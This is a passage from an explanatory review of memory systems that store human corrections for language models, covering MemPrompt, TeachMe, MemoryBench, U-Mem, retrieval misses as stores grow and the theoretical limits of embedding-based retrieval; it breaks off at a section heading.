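# Do memories of human corrections keep working as they grow? Retrieval misses, conflicting entries, context budgets and model upgrades

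## What is an alignment memory, and what must go right for a stored correction to work?

An alignment memory stores human corrections and preferences outside a language model, without changing the model itself. When someone tells a chatbot that it has misread a request, the surrounding software saves the remark as an entry, usually together with the situation that prompted it. When a related request arrives later, the software copies the remark into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers.

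Commercial products already work in a similar way. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, saves notes from users' corrections and loads them in later sessions, according to its documentation. ChatGPT has had a memory feature since April 2024, according to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*.

The other way to correct a model is to train the feedback into it. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers set in training. Fine-tuning adjusts those numbers on new examples to make the desired behaviour more likely. Researchers call information in the weights parametric. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) defines non-parametric information as information that sits in external storage and that software injects into the prompt when needed.

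A model can quickly use facts stored in its weights, but those facts are hard to manage. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user's birthday. The date is hard to locate in the weights, methods for deleting it are immature, and each new fact needs more fine-tuning. Most deployed agents therefore rely on stores that people can inspect. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that a direct edit to the weights also leaves no record of which fact it overwrote or how to restore it. With a text store, anyone who has access can open it and delete the offending line. However, text stores use more resources per query, and *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes another weakness as structural. Once a system has reduced an event to a sentence, later lookups may return a plausible summary instead of the evidence needed to check it.

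Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour when developers train a model on new data. Interference is a broader effect, where learning or storing one item makes another less reliable. It can occur in a text store as well as in a model's weights.

Adding a correction to a text file doesn't change the weights of the base model, the model that reads the entries, so it can't damage existing abilities such as arithmetic. That is a large part of the method's appeal. But the ten-thousandth correction may not work as well as the first, because several things must go right between the user's remark and the model's later answer.

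### MemPrompt, step by step

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022) present *MemPrompt* as the first demonstration that a large model could improve after deployment, without retraining, through a memory of user feedback. Their base model was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

1. The user asks a question. The model returns an answer and, in the same sentence, a statement of how it read the request. Worked examples at the top of the prompt teach it this format.
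2. The user checks the stated reading and, if it is wrong, writes a correction.
3. The system stores the pair in a growing table, with the question as the key and the correction as the value.
4. When a new question arrives, a retriever (the component that picks entries) compares it with the stored questions. For the word tasks it converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and computes the cosine similarity between the two lists. A score of 1 means that they point in the same direction.
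5. A similarity threshold, 0.9 for the word tasks, decides whether the closest entry is close enough. If it is, the system appends the stored correction to the new question. If not, the question goes to the model on its own.

In the paper's example, a user asks for a word similar to "good", and GPT-3 gives "wood" as a homophone, though the two words only rhyme. The user wanted a synonym and writes that "similar to" means "with similar meaning". Later someone asks for a word similar to "surprised". This question differs from the stored one by a single word, so the retriever finds the stored question, the system attaches the clarification to the new one, and GPT-3 gives "amazed" as a synonym.

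The user in this example only had to see the word "homophone", without knowing a synonym for "good". Madaan and colleagues regard this as a main advantage of the design, since people who already know the answer have little reason to ask. The advantage disappears if the stated reading doesn't match the answer. They concede that the model can state a wrong reading while answering correctly, or the reverse, though they found such cases rare in their tasks.

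The prompt also has to show GPT-3 how to use a correction, so some of its worked examples include a clarification and an answer that repeats the clarification's wording. If the clarification asks for a synonym, the answer begins "the synonym of". This repetition encourages the model to base its answer on the clarification.

All this assumes that two questions are similar exactly when the feedback they call for is similar, which the paper writes as x_i ∼ x_j ⇔ fb_i ∼ fb_j. The assumption plainly holds for "similar to good" and "similar to surprised". It is much less safe for moral questions, where faking a time sheet and lying to one's parents about a party share a principle but hardly any words.

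### What the early results established

Adding the memory raised accuracy on questions about word relations (synonyms, antonyms, homophones, definitions and example sentences) from 0.37 to 0.98. Accuracy on homophones rose most, from 0.13 to 0.98. Adding the memory, with a retriever trained for the purpose, also raised the score on ethical judgments with natural-language feedback from 34.4 to 45.2. When the feedback was one of ten moral categories, the score rose from 48.3 to 60.0.

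These numbers are dated, since they come from GPT-3, and the users were simulated. The simulated user responded to each mistake with a set probability, 0.5 in some runs, because real people cannot be expected to comment on every one. Its feedback came from the dataset, so none of it was vague or mistaken. The word-relation scores measure whether the model interpreted the request correctly. Madaan and colleagues did not score the answers separately, though they report that a correct interpretation almost always came with a correct answer. The task also contains only five relations, so although users can phrase a request for a synonym in many ways, a handful of distinct clarifications covers everything the simulated user could want. The score of 0.98 is therefore weak evidence about a store holding thousands of different corrections.

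The gains were smaller on the ethical tasks, which look more like real feedback. Understanding the question correctly was also less closely tied to reaching the correct verdict, with a correlation of 0.36 in the category version. A correction could fix the model's understanding of what the question was about and still leave the verdict wrong.

MemPrompt built on FBNet, a closely related system that the same four researchers described in *Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021). FBNet repairs scripts, which are ordered lists of steps toward a goal such as seeing an alligator at the zoo. If the base model's script allows driving before getting into the car, a user can write the general remark "Get in a car before driving". FBNet then uses a second model that MemPrompt lacks, the corrector, to turn that remark into a specific edit. The researchers trained the corrector on 843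 examples of faulty scripts, feedback and repairs, and left the base model unchanged.

FBNet produced exactly the expected edit 38% of the time when given feedback written for the script it was correcting, compared with 3.5% for a corrector trained without feedback. A harder test measured whether feedback could be reused. It paired 72 scripts with reworded or analogous versions, so that the feedback on an original should also repair its variant. The corrector got about 5 of the 72 variants exactly right without feedback (6.9%), 12 with feedback recalled from memory (16.7%), and 16 with the right feedback supplied directly (22.2%). The sample is small, but it suggests that recall errors explain only the difference between 12 and 16. The corrector failed to match the expected edit on the other 56 even with the right feedback. Exact matching also counts some acceptable repairs as failures. In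 a sample of 50 failures from the main test, the researchers judged about half to be acceptable repairs that were worded differently.

Madaan and colleagues listed the main limits of their approach. In practical deployments, the memory could grow by orders of magnitude. They tested one user at a time, but a shared system would have to handle incompatible entries. A poet might want "similar to" to mean "sounding alike", for instance, and the table would then hold two nearly identical keys with opposite values. The researchers also assumed that nobody would write harmful feedback on purpose. Other difficulties appear elsewhere in the paper. Irrelevant retrieved feedback caused some of the errors on the ethical task, and a rival method, which pasted recent feedback into the prompt, ran into the prompt's length limit. The claim that similar questions produce similar errors also holds only for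 a fixed model.

Their answer to growth was to use the memory as a temporary store between rounds of retraining, which would come a week to several months apart. The collected feedback would then help train the next version. Current products keep entries longer. Anthropic says that memory files in Claude Code stay in place until the user or Claude edits or deletes them, and OpenAI writes about memory for hundreds of millions of users over several years.

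### Four conditions, multiplied

For a stored correction to help with a later request, all of the following must hold:

- the store contains the correction, with the details that matter intact;
- the retriever finds it for this request, so that it is among the k entries that go into the prompt (k is the retrieval depth);
- the base model obeys it;
- the correction is still valid for this user, this task and the present state of the world.

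Storing a correction requires judgment. Many users just tell the assistant that it got something wrong, without asking it to remember the correction. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a system that infers lasting corrections from such remarks and tries to filter out those that concern only the current task. It can discard a useful correction or turn a passing instruction into a permanent rule. Rewriting a correction can also introduce errors. In *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (2026), a language model converts free-text comments into a question, a factual statement and general guidelines, and the quality of that conversion limits the quality of later prompts.

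A model may not follow a correction even when the right text is in its prompt. Anthropic describes loaded notes as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee that Claude will follow them strictly. A stored entry can also go out of date. OpenAI gives the example of a user who mentions being in Singapore and then goes home. The entry was accurate when the system wrote it and is still easy to retrieve, but a model that follows it will recommend takeaway food in Singapore.

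Write S for "the store contains the correction", R for "the retriever finds it", O for "the model obeys it" and V for "it is still valid". The chance that the correction helps is then

P(helps) = P(S) × P(R | S) × P(O | S, R) × P(V | S, R, O)

where the vertical bar means "given that". As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the four factors are 0.95, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.90. Each looks respectable. Their product is about 0.65, so roughly one correction in three fails to help. If the store then grows and retrieval falls to 0.60, the product drops to 0.46, and even a model that obeyed every retrieved entry would bring it back up only to 0.51.

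The "given that" matters because the same corrections tend to fail at more than one step. A vaguely worded correction, for example, is probably harder to find and harder to follow. Multiplying the overall success rates as if the steps were independent would count such failures twice and underestimate how often corrections work.

Recent benchmarks measure memory systems in a similar way. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) checks, for each relevant memory, whether any trace of it is in the store, whether its critical details survived, whether the system retrieved it, and whether the model used it to answer correctly. Each check applies only to memories that passed the one before. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) locates the weak step by swapping in a perfect retriever, then a perfect context, and measuring how much accuracy each swap recovers.

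Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, combined three ways of writing memories with three ways of retrieving them. Retrieval failures accounted for 11% to 46% of all questions, and failures to use a relevant memory for only 4% to 8%. Their retrieval category also includes cases where the store never held enough detail, so it mixes the first two conditions. The low rate of unused memories may not generalize, because the experiment used one model, GPT-5-mini, and the memories were facts from conversations. Using such a memory requires the model to repeat a fact, while following a correction may require it to depart from its usual behaviour, which could well fail more often.

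In ordinary use, it is hard to see which step failed. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows a small Qwen-3 model overwriting a stored fact about a car with an unrelated hiking preference. The paper argues that such errors are silent because the final answer still reads fluently. Product-level scores don't help much with diagnosis either, because a single percentage doesn't show whether failures lie in storage, retrieval or obedience. According to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, OpenAI's internal evaluations put ChatGPT's adherence to preferences at 71.3% in 2026, up from 55.3% in 2025, and its accuracy over time at 75.1%, up from 52.2%.

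The formula also leaves out the harm a memory can do. When storage, retrieval or obedience fails, the answer is usually the same as it would have been without the memory. But when the model obeys an outdated entry, the memory makes the answer worse, and this can also happen when the retriever returns an entry that never applied to the request. Tandon and colleagues tested misplaced feedback by giving FBNet remarks that belonged to other scripts. Its rate of exact repairs fell from 38% to 3%, slightly below the 3.5% of the corrector that had no feedback.

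## Does performance keep rising as corrections accumulate?

Each new correction makes the store more likely to contain what a later question needs, but the prompt has room for only a few corrections, so new ones can displace older ones. MemPrompt could hardly show this displacement, because a handful of clarifications covered its whole word task. Later experiments used larger and more varied stores, though few used corrections from real people.

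### TeachMe: more answers repaired than broken

*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, a question-answering system that shows its reasoning so that people can correct it. In the paper's example, a user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answers yes, on the premise that pennies contain magnetic metal. The user replies that a penny is copper and that a magnet cannot attract copper. TeachMe stores both facts, which later help it answer a question about a copper pan.

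For each new question, TeachMe retrieves up to five stored sentences with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. It adds these sentences to the model's input. For every answer option, the model attempts one proof starting from each retrieved sentence and one with no prescribed starting point. TeachMe chooses the option with the highest-scoring proof. The model's weights stay fixed.

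In the main experiment, the teacher was a program that stored the key fact behind the right answer, taken from the dataset, whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong. After this teaching, accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on 500 unseen science questions from the OBQA dataset, and from 73.6% to 75.9% on QuaRTz, a dataset about how one quantity affects another. Part of that gain only made up for accuracy lost by reasoning through proofs. The same model scored 75.2% and 74.1% when it answered directly, with no proofs or memory, so the taught system was 1.8 points ahead on each dataset.

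Dalvi Mishra and colleagues also tracked accuracy on OBQA as TeachMe worked through the training questions. Accuracy rose overall but dipped as the share seen went from 20% to 30%. They attribute the dip to distracting facts, which can support spurious proofs of wrong answers. The curve averages only three random orderings, so chance could also explain a small dip.

Other figures in the paper suggest that distraction does hurt performance, though. After teaching, 74 of the 500 OBQA answers changed from wrong to right, but the net gain was only 22. This implies that about 52 changed from right to wrong, if both figures describe the same run. Some of the repairs were also lucky. In a sample of 50, TeachMe reached 12 of the right answers through an incoherent proof built on a fact that merely shared words with the question.

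The researchers then examined 50 questions that TeachMe still got wrong:

- in 27 (54%), the memory contained the needed fact but the retriever missed it;
- in 12 (24%), the memory did not contain the fact;
- in 6 (12%), the retriever found the fact but the model reasoned badly from it;
- in 5 (10%), the model produced a good proof but gave a higher score to a proof of another answer.

Collecting more feedback can fix only the 24%, not the reasoning and scoring errors, and it gives the retriever more sentences to confuse. Retrieval was already weak at this size. In a separate test, BM25 placed the needed fact among the top five results for 51% of questions. Indexing each fact by the question that had prompted it, as MemPrompt does with feedback, lowered that to 36.6%.

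Eight real users, all from the researchers' organisation, also taught TeachMe by correcting its answers to five questions each. Its accuracy on 26 related questions rose from 38% to 55%. Across the eight users, 41 answers changed from wrong to right, but even with such a small memory, 7 changed from right to wrong. One of the seven was for a question about which animal breathes through gills. TeachMe had correctly chosen salmon, but switched to penguins after retrieving the fact that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns.

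The largest memory in these experiments held about 2,000 facts. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues warn that a deployed system could collect orders of magnitude more, and suggest that developers might eventually have to retrain the model on those facts.

### MemoryBench: feedback that doesn't carry over

Much human feedback is a comment on how well the system did a task, which is harder to apply to the next task than a fact is. *MEMORYBENCH* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of feedback by combining 11 public datasets in English and Chinese, with tasks ranging from answering questions about long conversations to drafting court judgments. One language model, Qwen3-32B, played the user and criticised the answers of a smaller one, Qwen3-8B. In a check on 200 tasks, human judges could not reliably tell the larger model's comments from those of human writers.

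The researchers grouped the tasks into open-domain, academic and legal sets of roughly 1,200 to 1,480 cases each. Four-fifths of each set supplied dialogues with feedback for the memory, and the rest served as test cases. Each store therefore held about 1,000 dialogues.

The study compared three purpose-built memory systems with plain retrieval. A-Mem has a language model write a note about each text and link it to related notes. Mem0 extracts the important points and uses them to add, update or delete entries. MemoryOS moves material between short-term, mid-term and long-term stores. The plain retrievers saved the dialogues, whole or message by message, and searched them with BM25 or embeddings.

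None of the three consistently beat plain retrieval. MemoryOS did better on the two groups of tasks with short inputs, but it came last in the academic and legal domains. The table's scores are normalised within each dataset, and higher is better. The "likes" columns come from a separate experiment, in which the memory held dialogues the simulated user had marked with a like.

| System | Academic, written feedback | Academic, likes | Legal, written feedback | Legal, likes |
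|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.715 | 0.715 | 0.464 | 0.464 |
| Best plain retriever | 0.719 | 0.695 | 0.501 | 0.502 |
| A-Mem | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.468 | 0.489 |
| Mem0 | 0.697 | 0.673 | 0.445 | 0.436 |
| MemoryOS | 0.621 | 0.707 | 0.429 | 0.446 |
| Fine-tuning | not tested | 0.719 | not tested | 0.483 |

In Ai and colleagues' tests with written feedback, only one of the seven memory systems beat the unaided model on academic tasks, one of six did on open-domain tasks, and four of seven did on legal tasks. These scores don't really support their statement that systems with memory mostly outperformed the model on its own.

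The model usually improved when it reread a whole dialogue, including the user's comments, and answered the same question again. Its score for naming the right crimes in 2,505 Chinese legal cases, for example, rose from 0.921 to 0.955. Most of that benefit disappeared when the systems had to store the feedback in memory and retrieve it. The researchers tested this by asking the same questions that had produced the stored feedback. One plain retriever indexes each dialogue by its original question, so it should have found the right dialogue almost every time. Yet it raised the academic score only from 0.722 to 0.727 and the legal score from 0.467 to 0.472, and its open-domain score fell slightly. Retrieval misses are therefore an unlikely explanation. The prompt had room for five dialogues, so four unrelated ones may have come along with the right one. Ai and colleagues suspect that irrelevant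 entries lowered the quality of the answers.

They also added the dialogues in batches of 100 and repeated the test after each batch. Performance fluctuated a lot, most of all on academic and legal tasks. Each of those test sets has only about 240 cases, so some of the movement is probably noise. Still, performance didn't show the steady rise one would hope for from a system that learns.

Some memory systems were also slow. MemoryOS took 15 to 21 seconds to store an average case and Mem0 took 2 to 5, while A-Mem and the plain retrievers took well under a second. Mem0 slowed down as its store grew. It took more than 10 hours to store 1,200 legal dialogues containing answers that the simulated user had copied, and then about 22 minutes to answer each question. The test used one open-source version of Mem0 with default settings, and plain retrieval over the same dialogues ran normally.

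The fine-tuning row in the table comes from a side experiment. Ai and colleagues consider written comments poorly suited to supervised fine-tuning, so they trained the model to imitate answers that the simulated user had liked, 257 academic and 221 legal. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. On academic tasks, fine-tuning scored 0.714, slightly above the unaided model. Every memory system scored below the unaided model, and the best reached 0.694. On legal tasks, the best plain retriever won, and fine-tuning practically tied with the best memory system.

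This comparison is weak evidence about corrections, because a liked answer contains no correction and the memory systems received a different and larger set of dialogues. It does show that a few hundred examples can be enough for fine-tuning to match a memory system when the feedback is simple approval.

### U-Mem: no decline up to 1,000 tasks

*Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its system, U-Mem, learned from a pool of up to 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. As the pool grew, the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 37.8% to 52.4% with no significant decline.

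When the base model fails a training question, U-Mem asks a stronger model for a correct solution. If that model also fails, U-Mem gives it a code interpreter. If it still fails, U-Mem turns to a human expert, although Gemini 3 Pro replaced the expert in the experiments. U-Mem then compares the failed attempt with the correct one and stores up to three lessons.

U-Mem also learns which lessons help. It scores each stored lesson m for a question q as

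score(m) = 0.9 × similarity(q, m) + 0.1 × u

where u is a random draw from the system's current estimate of how useful the lesson is. The estimate goes up when the model answers correctly with the lesson and wrongly without it. New lessons have uncertain estimates, so their draws vary widely and some of them get a trial. U-Mem also merges similar lessons and deletes duplicates.

This management contributed to the gain but doesn't account for most of it. Accuracy was 49.2% when the system only added lessons. It was 47.8% when the system retrieved by similarity alone, which still preserved 10 of the 14.6 points gained.

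Entry quality is one likely reason for the difference from MemoryBench. U-Mem extracts its lessons from correct solutions, whereas a MemoryBench entry is a raw dialogue that can include the model's failed answers. The task also matters. On HotpotQA, the system can check whether a lesson helped because each answer is either right or wrong, but nobody can check a comment on creative writing that way.

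Whether performance keeps rising probably depends most on how much the stored cases overlap with new ones. U-Mem's training and test questions come from the same dataset, while a MemoryBench store mixes several kinds of task. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.888 between U-Mem's gains on different benchmarks and the similarity of training and test questions, but with only four benchmarks that estimate is uncertain. TeachMe's rising curve also depended on overlap. The experiment used a new split of QuaRTz because the training and test questions in the original split deliberately shared no key facts. None of these experiments varied overlap alone, so this explanation is still a guess.

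U-Mem's main experiment lists 2,000 HotpotQA training questions and also ended at 52.4%, so if it was a separate run from the curve, the second thousand questions did not raise accuracy. The curve also comes from a weak base model with much room to improve. With DeepSeek-chat, a stronger model, the memory raised HotpotQA accuracy only from 58.9% to 61.2%. U-Mem also put only a few lessons into each prompt, because accuracy fell when the researchers retrieved more.

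### Is it the number of entries that matters, or what they contain?

Several 2026 studies vary the size of the store. Most concern agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps, and the stored entries are mainly records of earlier attempts.

Performance rose most clearly with the largest of these stores. In *Hybrid Self-evolving Structured Memory for GUI Agents* (2026), an agent completed 19.5% of its Amazon tasks with 500 stored attempts, 31.7% with 1,000 and 63.4% with 8,000. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) tested one store at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its entries. Success on simulated household tasks rose at every step. Success on web tasks dipped at 50% and then recovered to 20.9%, compared with 18.2% without a memory. The suggested explanation is that a half-full store has enough entries to return plausible but unhelpful matches, but too few to return good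 ones reliably. That could also explain TeachMe's dip, which would then not indicate a lasting decline.

Performance did decline with other memory stores. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), an agent that stored everything improved at first, then levelled off and got worse. A selective version of the same memory reached about 70% to 72% success with only 120 to 150 entries. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) also reports a decline, but one caused by repeated rewriting.

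Much of this disagreement seems to come from what the extra entries contain. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) tests the number of entries and their content separately, using travel-planning tasks. As entries were added, performance changed unevenly, with its lowest point in the middle and no consistent collapse. The researchers then held the number of entries fixed and changed how they related to the current task. With an embedding-based retriever, unrelated entries lowered the agent's score for adopting new information by 0.18, compared with 0.46 for entries that repeated earlier history and 0.44 for entries that conflicted with the current entry.

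People tend to correct an assistant repeatedly on the same few subjects, so a memory of their corrections will fill up with near-duplicates and revisions, the kinds of entries that did the most harm in that test.

Faulty entries crowd out good ones in a similar way. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a store that grew to 400 entries, where three-quarters of the new entries were failed attempts at the same tasks. Of the top five entries retrieved, 12.4% were relevant, compared with 20.2% when the new entries were clean. The retrieved entries were still very similar to the query, because a failed attempt at a task closely resembles a successful one. A vague or mistaken correction could be retrieved for the same reason.

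*Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* (2026) compressed one body of experience into memories of different sizes. Larger memories returned more relevant entries, but the agent did best with a memory of intermediate size. A developer who monitors only retrieval scores could therefore miss a decline in the answers. In *COUNTERMEM* (2026), where storage space was limited, keeping the corrections that had helped most scored 5.5 points higher than choosing them by similarity.

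Irrelevant entries can also do harm. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026) kept the necessary evidence in the store and added only irrelevant conversations. Reliability could still change as the store grew, depending on the agent, its search tools and the number of searches it could make. A claim that a memory "scales to" some number of entries means little unless it includes those conditions.

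### How far has anyone tested human feedback?

Few of these curves involve real people. The main exceptions come from Databricks, a company that sells the kind of software it tested. *MemAlign* describes a memory for language models that grade the output of other models. Human experts explain where a grade is wrong, and the system stores general principles along with specific examples. Grading improved visibly after 2 to 10 examples. Databricks ran the system with up to 1,000 examples, but beyond 50 it reports only speed and cost, not quality.

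Databricks' *Memory scaling for AI agents* applies the same method to an assistant that answers business questions by querying a company's databases. The assistant's score rose from near zero to 70% as it stored more human-labelled examples, ending about 5% above a version with instructions written by experts. In another test, the assistant learned from past user conversations that a language model had filtered for helpfulness, and its score rose from 2.5% to over 50% after 62 records. The low starting points suggest that the early entries supplied basic information the assistant had no other way to know, such as which tables to use. Corrections have less room to improve a model that is already competent. Databricks also reports that some agents reused wrong results from earlier runs with more confidence than before.

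Most experiments on personal preferences use simulated users. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) fills an empty memory with feedback from 40 people in one setting and 20 in another. Each person supplies only 30 of the 1,200 scenarios in a learning phase in the first setting, and 45 of 900 in the second. The learning curve comes from repeated passes over the same scenarios, so it doesn't show what happens as one person's preferences accumulate over years. *PACIFIC* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 61.75% to 59.5% when the number of preferences in the prompt rose from 5 to 25. That test had no retriever, so it measures how well a model handles a longer list.

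The tests therefore show only that a memory of accurate entries can keep improving answers to similar questions, with some dips, up to roughly 2,000 facts or lessons from about 1,000 tasks. The memories tested with up to 8,000 entries held records of agents' attempts. When the entries came from comments on varied work, even 1,000 dialogues brought little or no reliable gain.

Any claim about how well memory works with tens of thousands of human corrections is extrapolation. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) hypothesizes a "memory scaling law", in which error falls toward a floor set by the model and the task as experience, storage and reading capacity grow together. The hypothesis assumes that the quality of the entries and the mix of tasks stay fairly stable, which probably wouldn't hold over years of corrections from changing users. The opposite prediction, that performance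 must eventually collapse as the store of corrections grows, has not been tested directly either.

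## Why are relevant corrections not retrieved?

Retrieval misses accounted for 54% of the errors in the TeachMe sample, even though that memory was small. A retriever can miss a correction because the correction looks unlike the new request, because unrelated entries outscore it, or because one embedding per text can't represent every combination of entries that requests might need. The first two causes probably account for most misses in a memory of corrections, though most of the recent theoretical work is about the third.

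### Corrections that look unlike the request

One MemPrompt example pairs a false time sheet with a lie to one's parents about a party. The two situations differ in topic as well as wording, so embeddings don't place them close together either. Madaan and colleagues found that off-the-shelf retrievers failed on such pairs.

The researchers first tried to train a better measure of similarity. They trained a function f to turn each situation x into an embedding, by minimising

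(cos(f(x_i), f(x_j)) − cos(fb_i, fb_j))²

where cos is cosine similarity and fb is the feedback on each situation. The aim was to give two situations similar embeddings whenever their feedback was similar. The training was unstable. Madaan and colleagues put this down to very different situations having identical feedback, a pattern that is hard to learn from limited data.

Their second attempt, a retriever named GUD-IR, compares predicted feedback with stored feedback. A separate language model, trained on situations paired with their feedback, generates a rough guess at the feedback a new request calls for, and the retriever finds the stored feedback closest to that guess. In the party example, a guess such as "lying to your parents" would be much closer to a stored remark about lying to an employer than the two situations are to each other.

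Adding a memory searched by ordinary sentence embeddings raised GPT-3's score on these ethical questions from 34.4 to 38.5, a gain of 4.1 points. Using GUD-IR for retrieval instead raised the score to 45.2, a further 6.7 points. Improving the retriever therefore helped more than adding the memory with an ordinary retriever.

However, the corrections a model least expects may be the hardest for GUD-IR to find. People write corrections because a model misread something, and if the model that writes the guess is prone to the same misreading, its guess will probably repeat it.

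Madaan and colleagues also examined a sample of cases in which GPT-3 had stated the wrong understanding of an ethical question:

- in 30%, the stated understanding was acceptable and only worded differently from the reference;
- in 50%, an unimportant detail had distracted the model, and bad retrieval caused about 30% of these cases;
- in 18%, the retriever had supplied an irrelevant entry.

Retrieval thus played a part in about a third of the sample, or nearly half of the real errors. In one such case, someone had looked at an ex-girlfriend's Instagram page and felt great because she was no longer as pretty. The retriever returned feedback about looking at someone's social media, but the applicable principle was about judging people by their looks. The model called the behaviour "good", while the reference verdict was "bad". It's unclear from the analysis whether the memory contained a better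 entry, so some of these cases may be gaps in the memory rather than retrieval misses.

Matching was much easier on the word tasks, where retrieved feedback helped 97% of the time.

Newer embedding models still have trouble with this kind of match. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on BRIGHT, a benchmark of complex questions whose relevant documents often share few keywords with them. After fine-tuning on some of the questions, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a large embedding model, retrieved 98% of the relevant documents for those questions but only 24.5% for new questions in the same categories. The figures for the smaller DistilBERT were 96% and 15%. A model can memorise which dissimilar texts belong together without learning a rule that works for new pairs. BRIGHT contains no corrections, but the pattern resembles what Madaan and colleagues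 ran into.

### Crowding in a growing store

A correction can also drop out of the results even though its similarity to the request hasn't changed, because each new entry might score higher despite being irrelevant.

A toy model shows how this works. It is an illustration with invented assumptions, not a measurement. Suppose the store holds N unrelated entries whose similarity scores are independent draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the right entry scores 4 standard deviations above their mean. Any one unrelated entry then has a chance of about 1 in 32,000 of scoring higher. The right entry ranks first only if all N of them score lower:

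P(first) = Φ(4)^N

where Φ(4), about 0.99997, is the share of the bell curve that lies below 4 standard deviations.

| Unrelated entries (N) | Expected number scoring higher | Chance of ranking first | Chance of a place in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.997 | over 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.73 | over 0.999 |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| 1,000,000 | 32 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

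Retrieving five entries per request recovers the relevant correction for most requests when the memory holds 100,000 entries, but it doesn't help at a million. It also makes the prompt longer and adds more irrelevant text.

Whether the right entry ranks first depends even more on how far it scores above the others. An entry 3 standard deviations above the mean ranks first 87% of the time among 100 entries and 26% of the time among 1,000. At 4.9 standard deviations, it still ranks first about 95% of the time among 100,000. The same store can therefore work well for corrections that closely match later requests and fail for those that match loosely. The loosely matching corrections are also the first to be missed as the store grows.

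Retrieval from a real store could be worse or better than in the toy model. Corrections on the same few subjects aren't independent draws, and many of them will score far above the average entry, so crowding could start with far fewer than 10,000 entries. But a growing store also gains relevant entries. Madaan and colleagues found that MemPrompt retrieved more relevant past examples as its memory filled.

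Researchers call this effect "drowning in documents". In *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) added a million passages from MS MARCO, a web-search dataset, to SciFact, a smaller collection for checking scientific claims. Recall@10, the share of relevant documents that appear in the top ten results, fell by roughly 20%. They describe the experiment as preliminary.

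They also worked out a toy model in which a document is a list of n items and an embedding has d numbers. The chance that a random irrelevant document outscores the relevant one is of the order of e^(−d/n), leaving out constants. Longer relevant documents are therefore more likely to be outscored, because one embedding has to represent more content. If this carries over to corrections, irrelevant entries should outscore the relevant one less often in a store of short remarks on single points than in a store of whole dialogues.

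The effect can be minor at a small scale. In *LMMR*, Song, Zhuang and Shi (2026) enlarged the pool of candidate paragraphs for each HotpotQA question from 10 to 50 by adding paragraphs that resembled the question. With a standard retrieval method, the final-answer score fell only from 59.2 to 58.3. But 50 paragraphs is a tiny store, and the toy model predicts little crowding at that size.

### Can one embedding express every combination?

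Some requests need several corrections at once. For example, drafting a refund email might need one about tone and another about company policy. The retriever can return exactly those two only if some query embedding has them as its two nearest neighbours. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many dimensions embeddings need so that every possible combination can be retrieved by some query embedding.

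Take a store of n entries and require that, for each set of k entries, some query scores all k above all the others, with a gap of at least 2γ. The number γ is the margin, which protects the ranking against small errors. The current version of the paper proves that the embedding dimension d, the count of numbers in each embedding, must satisfy

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from n.

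The proof is a packing argument. All embeddings have length 1. Two queries that retrieve different sets must rank at least two entries in opposite orders, so their embeddings must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query embeddings therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the large ball can hold at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d small ones. Each combination has its own small ball, so this also limits the number of combinations, and rearranging gives the bound.

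For n = 10,000, k = 10 and γ = 0.1, there are about 2.7 × 10³³ combinations. The logarithm of that number is about 77, and log(1 + 10) is about 2.4. The quotient is 32.1, so the embeddings need at least 33 dimensions.

Common embeddings have between several hundred and about 4,000 dimensions, so the bound alone doesn't explain misses in a store of this size. Even for 10 billion documents, it requires only 90 dimensions when k is 10. A memory of corrections also doesn't need to be able to retrieve every combination of ten entries, since most combinations will never be relevant to any request. When a request needs only one correction, a query embedding identical to that correction's own would always rank it first.

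A lower bound can understate how many dimensions are necessary, so Weller and colleagues also ran a best-case experiment. They left out language and adjusted the query and document embeddings directly until every pair of documents was retrievable. This took more than 18 dimensions for 100 documents, while the lower bound is 4. By extrapolation, they estimate that 768 dimensions would be enough for every pair among 1.7 million documents, which is far more than the number of corrections in any memory in the published tests. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, needed far fewer dimensions in a similar experiment with a different training objective, so part of the gap between the experiment and the lower bound comes from the method used to find the embeddings.

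### The LIMIT test

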